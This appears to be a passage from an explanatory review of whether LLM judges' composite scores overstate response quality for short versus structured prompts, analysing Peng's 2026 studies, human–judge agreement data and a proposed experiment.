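If the judge is equally generous on the composite for both kinds of prompt, the generosity cancels out. For Chinese business tasks, the result is (4.777 − 3.817) − (4.370 − 4.500), or 1.09. Peng's figures give these results:

| Language | Business | Technical | Travel | All tasks |
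|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.09 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.57 |
| English | 1.77 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.97 |
| Japanese | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.33 |

Every figure is positive, so short prompts always looked better on the composite than on goal alignment. In Chinese and English, the effect was largest for business and smallest for travel, as Peng's explanation predicts. In Japanese, the kind of task made almost no difference.

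This is the most consistent pattern in Peng's data, but it doesn't show whether the composite is too high for short prompts or too low for structured ones. In English the second seems more likely, because structured prompts scored only 2.90 on the composite but 4.23 on goal alignment. Peng suspects that the labelled headings in the English prompts led models to write in a format that the composite's criteria penalised.

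The models may also have answered the short prompts with more randomness than the structured ones. The follow-up gives a temperature of 0.7 for the short prompts and 0 for the structured ones, but the March paper gives 0 for every prompt, even though the Chinese averages in the two papers are identical.

### A third study with other models

Peng (2026), in *Structured Intent as a Protocol-Like Communication Layer*, ran the tasks again on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepSeek-V3 was still the judge, but it no longer scored its own responses. The 3,240 responses show which of the goal alignment results replicate, but not whether the composite overstates quality, because Peng had stopped using it by then.

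Business tasks still had the lowest goal alignment with short prompts, at 4.24, compared with 4.54 for technical tasks and 4.61 for travel. They also still gained the most from hand-written structured prompts, which raised their score to 4.75. But structured prompts no longer lowered the travel score, which rose slightly to 4.67.

In English, the hand-written structured prompts again scored lower than the short ones, averaging 4.25 against 4.50. When an AI tool expanded the short English prompts into the same eight elements, the average rose to 4.97. The wording of a structured prompt evidently matters a good deal, which is another reason not to treat the English results as purely a comparison of vague and detailed requests.

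By this point goal alignment also showed a ceiling effect. The AI-expanded prompts and two other popular formats for structured prompts all averaged between 4.93 and 4.98.

The third study also asked 50 people to try a task of their own with a short prompt, then with an AI-expanded one, then with an expanded prompt they had edited. Their average satisfaction rose from 3.16 to 3.66 to 4.04. Unlike the rest of Peng's evidence, these ratings come from real users judging responses to their own requests. But everyone went through the steps in the same order, so practice and having seen earlier answers may have affected the later ratings. Nobody scored these responses on the composite, so the study can't show whether it would have overstated their quality.

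### Full marks with details missing

In May, Peng (2026) tried a more detailed measure in *Dimension-Level Intent Fidelity Evaluation for Large Language Models*. Each of 30 tasks had one prompt with all eight elements and seven that each left out one element other than the "what," which names the task. Six models answered in Chinese, and three of them also answered in English and Japanese, for 2,880 responses in total.

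DeepSeek-V3 gave each response an overall score for goal alignment from 1 to 5. It then compared the response with the full prompt, element by element, and gave 0, 0.5 or 1 for how well each one matched. The fidelity score is the weighted total:

fidelity = Σ wᵢ fᵢ

Here fᵢ is the mark for element i and wᵢ is its weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Peng gave more weight to the elements that should matter most for each kind of task.

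Suppose the full payroll prompt had named the clients as readers and the renewals as the purpose, and all eight elements had equal weight. Response X misses these two elements but matches the other six, so its fidelity is 6/8, or 0.75. Response Y gets half a mark for purpose and full marks for the rest, so its fidelity is 7.5/8, or 0.94. Peng also recorded a structural score, which measures only whether a response has something in each slot. X would get full structural marks because it has readers and a purpose, even though they are the wrong ones.

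In Chinese, 370 of 1,440 responses (25.7%) received a 5 overall despite a fidelity score below 0.8. In English, the share was 58.6% of the 634 responses, out of 720, that had both scores. DeepSeek-V3 was not among the models that answered in English, so the higher English figure can't be the result of DeepSeek-V3 scoring its own responses too highly. But different sets of models answered in the two languages, so the difference between the percentages may not be due to language.

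These figures don't show that composite scores overstate quality. The score that didn't reflect the faults was a single overall judgement, while fidelity, which did, is a composite. Fidelity's criteria come from what the user wanted instead of general qualities such as structure. The May results also weaken the March study because they cast doubt on goal alignment, which Peng used in March to argue that the composite was misleading.

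A 5 from the judge can be reasonable even when the fidelity score is low, because seven of the eight prompts for each task left something out and the judge gave its overall score before it received the full specification. Peng describes three responses that got full marks with important content missing. One lacked a method of analysis, one lacked a strategic rationale and one ignored the intended audience. In each case, Peng had removed that element from the prompt. The responses didn't give the user what they wanted, but the model didn't have the missing information when it wrote them, and neither did the judge when it gave the overall score.

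*Intent Signal Theory* puts this limit in mathematical terms:

I(v; response) ≤ I(v; prompt, model)

Here v is a detail the user has in mind, such as the intended reader, and I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The response can't contain more information about the detail than the prompt and the model's training do together. If both contain almost none, a better model won't help. Peng calls this a theorem, and the inequality is a standard result, but the conclusion depends on assuming that the model can't guess the detail. It also applies only to a single exchange, because a model can learn the detail by asking the user.

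Hidden details can't be the whole explanation, though, because removing an element hardly changed the average fidelity score. In the 795 of 2,520 cases that Peng classed as recoverable, fidelity rose by an average of 0.118 after the removal. In the other 1,725, it fell by an average of 0.061. Across all cases, the average fall was less than 0.01, whereas completely losing one of eight equally weighted elements would lower the score by 0.125.

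Most of the faults may have involved details the prompt did state. Full marks from the judge would then be harder to justify, which would strengthen Peng's case. Alternatively, the fidelity score may be too imprecise to reflect a missing element, which would weaken the case.

### What people thought of the same responses

Two people, who were research collaborators, scored 60 of the responses without seeing the judge's scores. The table shows their average overall score and fidelity score for each group:

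| Responses | Number | People: overall | Judge: overall | People: fidelity | Judge: fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge gave 5, fidelity below 0.8 | 25 | 3.12 | 5.00 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Judge gave 5, fidelity 0.9 or more | 15 | 3.90 | 5.00 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Responses to full prompts | 10 | 3.90 | 4.90 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Judge gave 3 or less | 10 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.62 | 0.72 |

Peng emphasises the first row, where people scored the low-fidelity responses 1.88 points lower than the judge did. But people also scored the high-fidelity responses 1.10 points lower, so more than half of the 1.88-point gap reflects the judge's general leniency towards responses it scored highly. The remaining 0.78 points are associated with low fidelity. If the scores vary about as much in both groups, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.3.

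The raters hardly agreed on the overall scores (kappa = 0.006). For the responses that the judge scored 3 or less, the rater who already knew Peng's method gave an average of 2.40, while the other gave 3.60. Still, both raters scored the low-fidelity group below the high-fidelity group, by 0.63 and 0.93 points, which is the best sign that the difference is real.

Peng also reports that people's fidelity scores correlated with the judge's at 0.695, compared with 0.251 for overall scores. The overall correlation was unlikely to be much higher, because Peng chose 40 of the 60 responses for their overall score of 5 from the judge, and identical scores can't reflect differences in people's opinions of those responses.

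The headline percentages depend heavily on the grader. In the fidelity columns, people gave lower scores than the judge in every group. Their average was below 0.8 even for responses that the judge had scored 0.9 or more, including when the model had received the full prompt. If people had been the graders, a much larger share of responses would probably have fallen below the 0.8 cut-off, including many that the judge considered faithful.

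### Open-ended and constrained tasks

Other researchers have compared judges across kinds of task, but mostly by measuring how well the judges agree with people. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a model judge and three people scored participants' work on three tasks. The judge's scores matched the people's more closely on an image-generation task with a fixed target than on two open-ended tasks. The people also agreed less with one another on the open-ended tasks, so the paper attributes the lower correlations to the tasks rather than to the judge.

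*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison because it changed only the rubric and kept the same responses, five judges and three people. On task quality, agreement between judges and people was 0.418, or 88% of the agreement among people. On two rubrics that were more subjective, it was 0.207 and 0.239, or 58% and 66%. Those percentages imply that agreement among people fell by about a quarter, from 0.47 to 0.36, while agreement between judges and people fell by roughly half. Subjectivity alone therefore doesn't explain why judges do worse on subjective rubrics.

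A judge can disagree with people by being too harsh, so low agreement doesn't by itself show overstatement. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) gives more direct evidence that judges tended to be generous when they rated one response at a time without a reference answer, because most responses look good in isolation. Open-ended requests rarely come with a reference answer, so this generosity probably affects them most. Macocco and colleagues found similarly lenient verdicts on the prompt "Explain a belief".

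Judges are sometimes stricter than people. GPT-5.1 was stricter than physicians on the ClinConsensus checklists, and most of the judges in the rubric study by Rao and Callison-Burch gave lower marks than people did. Both studies used specific criteria, so it's plausible that judges are lenient when a standard is too vague to give them specific faults to look for. But the studies used different models and tasks, and none varied only the vagueness of the standard.

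A judge that is equally lenient about everything misleads only people who take its scores at face value. In the audit of essay judges, Sunkavalli corrected for each judge's severity and checked whether this changed the ranking of the judges by how closely they matched human scores. The order changed for 16 of 66 pairs of judges, but the largest change was 0.029, far below the 0.107 that chance alone could produce. Leniency is a bigger problem when a judge is more lenient about vague prompts, because it then also distorts comparisons between prompts.

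### Health and teaching

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used model judges on medical tasks. Among the 13 that reported how often a judge agreed with experts, the median agreement was 83%. Agreement was 89% when a judge checked individual facts in accounts of hospital stays, but 73% for mental health counselling, where the criteria were more subjective.

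The pattern has exceptions. The lowest agreement, 66%, came from a narrow task in which the judge classified medical term matches as correct, broader, narrower or unrelated. One of the highest correlations, 0.94, came from rating behaviour in sensitive psychological conversations, which seems much more open to interpretation. The studies also used different judges, scales and experts, so the kind of task is only one possible reason for the differences.

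How agreement with experts is defined can affect how reliable a judge appears more than the task does. In one of the studies, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. Reporting only the first figure would make the judge look far more reliable.

In their review, Li and colleagues also found that judges sometimes mistook good presentation for good content. Judges rewarded fluent text that contained errors, took clear organisation for completeness and treated an assertive tone as a sign of expertise. An automatic examiner for medical students marked leniently until it was told to be strict. In studies of medical coding, judges confused long-standing conditions with new diagnoses, which made the models they scored look better than they were. These cases are the closest the medical literature comes to showing that judges overstate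 quality, but Li and colleagues don't report how often they happen or compare detailed requests with vague ones.

*Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (2025) compared several AI systems that design learning activities. A model judge's scores for the systems differed by less than 7% of the scale, and all the systems scored near the maximum on several criteria. Expert teachers described clearer differences in their written comments, but their numerical ratings were as inconclusive as the judge's. The general rubric seems to have hidden the differences no matter who used it.

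### Longer conversations

All of Peng's controlled experiments scored a single response to a single prompt. In a conversation, the payroll employee could reply that the analysis is for clients and get a better version a minute later. A composite score for the first response would still be too high, but the error would matter less.

In a conversation, a model can also miss the user's intent in new ways, such as by forgetting a requirement from an earlier message. A composite that scores each reply separately could fail to detect this, because a rater who reads only the latest message may think a fluent, well-organised reply is complete. In the voice assistant ranking, complaints about poor content became more important after the tenth turn, which suggests that early replies are a poor guide to later ones. However, that ranking used votes, so it is not evidence about composites.

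### How to test it

An easy first step would be to reuse Peng's published responses. A judge from another company could score each response twice on the five criteria, once alongside the short prompt and once alongside the structured one. Because the response would stay the same, any difference between the two composite scores would come from the prompt, apart from random variation. If the vehicle market analysis scored 4.8 with the short prompt and 4.3 with the structured one, the short prompt alone would have added half a point. Scoring all 180 responses to short prompts and 180 to structured ones this way would take only 720 sets of scores.

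This test would measure how much the prompt changes the composite score, but not which score is right. To find that out, an evaluator needs real users who write down their purpose before they write any prompt. For each purpose, the user would then write a bare request and a detailed one, and the same models would answer both. Raters who saw the prompt but not the purpose would score the responses on the usual five criteria. The users would rate how well each response served their purpose, without knowing which prompt had produced it. Unlike Peng's judge, they would apply the same standard to the responses from both prompts.

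The formula for relative overstatement would then use the users' ratings in place of goal alignment. Suppose the composites average 4.6 for bare requests and 4.5 for detailed ones, while users' ratings average 3.4 and 4.1. The relative overstatement is (4.6 − 3.4) − (4.5 − 4.1), or 0.8 points. If results for individual users had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, roughly 200 users would give an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.3 points.

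A separate group should rate how many different responses each bare request could reasonably call for. If ambiguity is the cause, the overstatement should grow with these ratings within business tasks and within travel tasks, not only between the two. Repeating the study in several languages, with the same models in each, would show whether the differences between Peng's Chinese, English and Japanese results came from the languages or from the way the prompts were written. Asking users to rate the work again after sending their corrections would show how much of the overstatement remains after an ordinary conversation.
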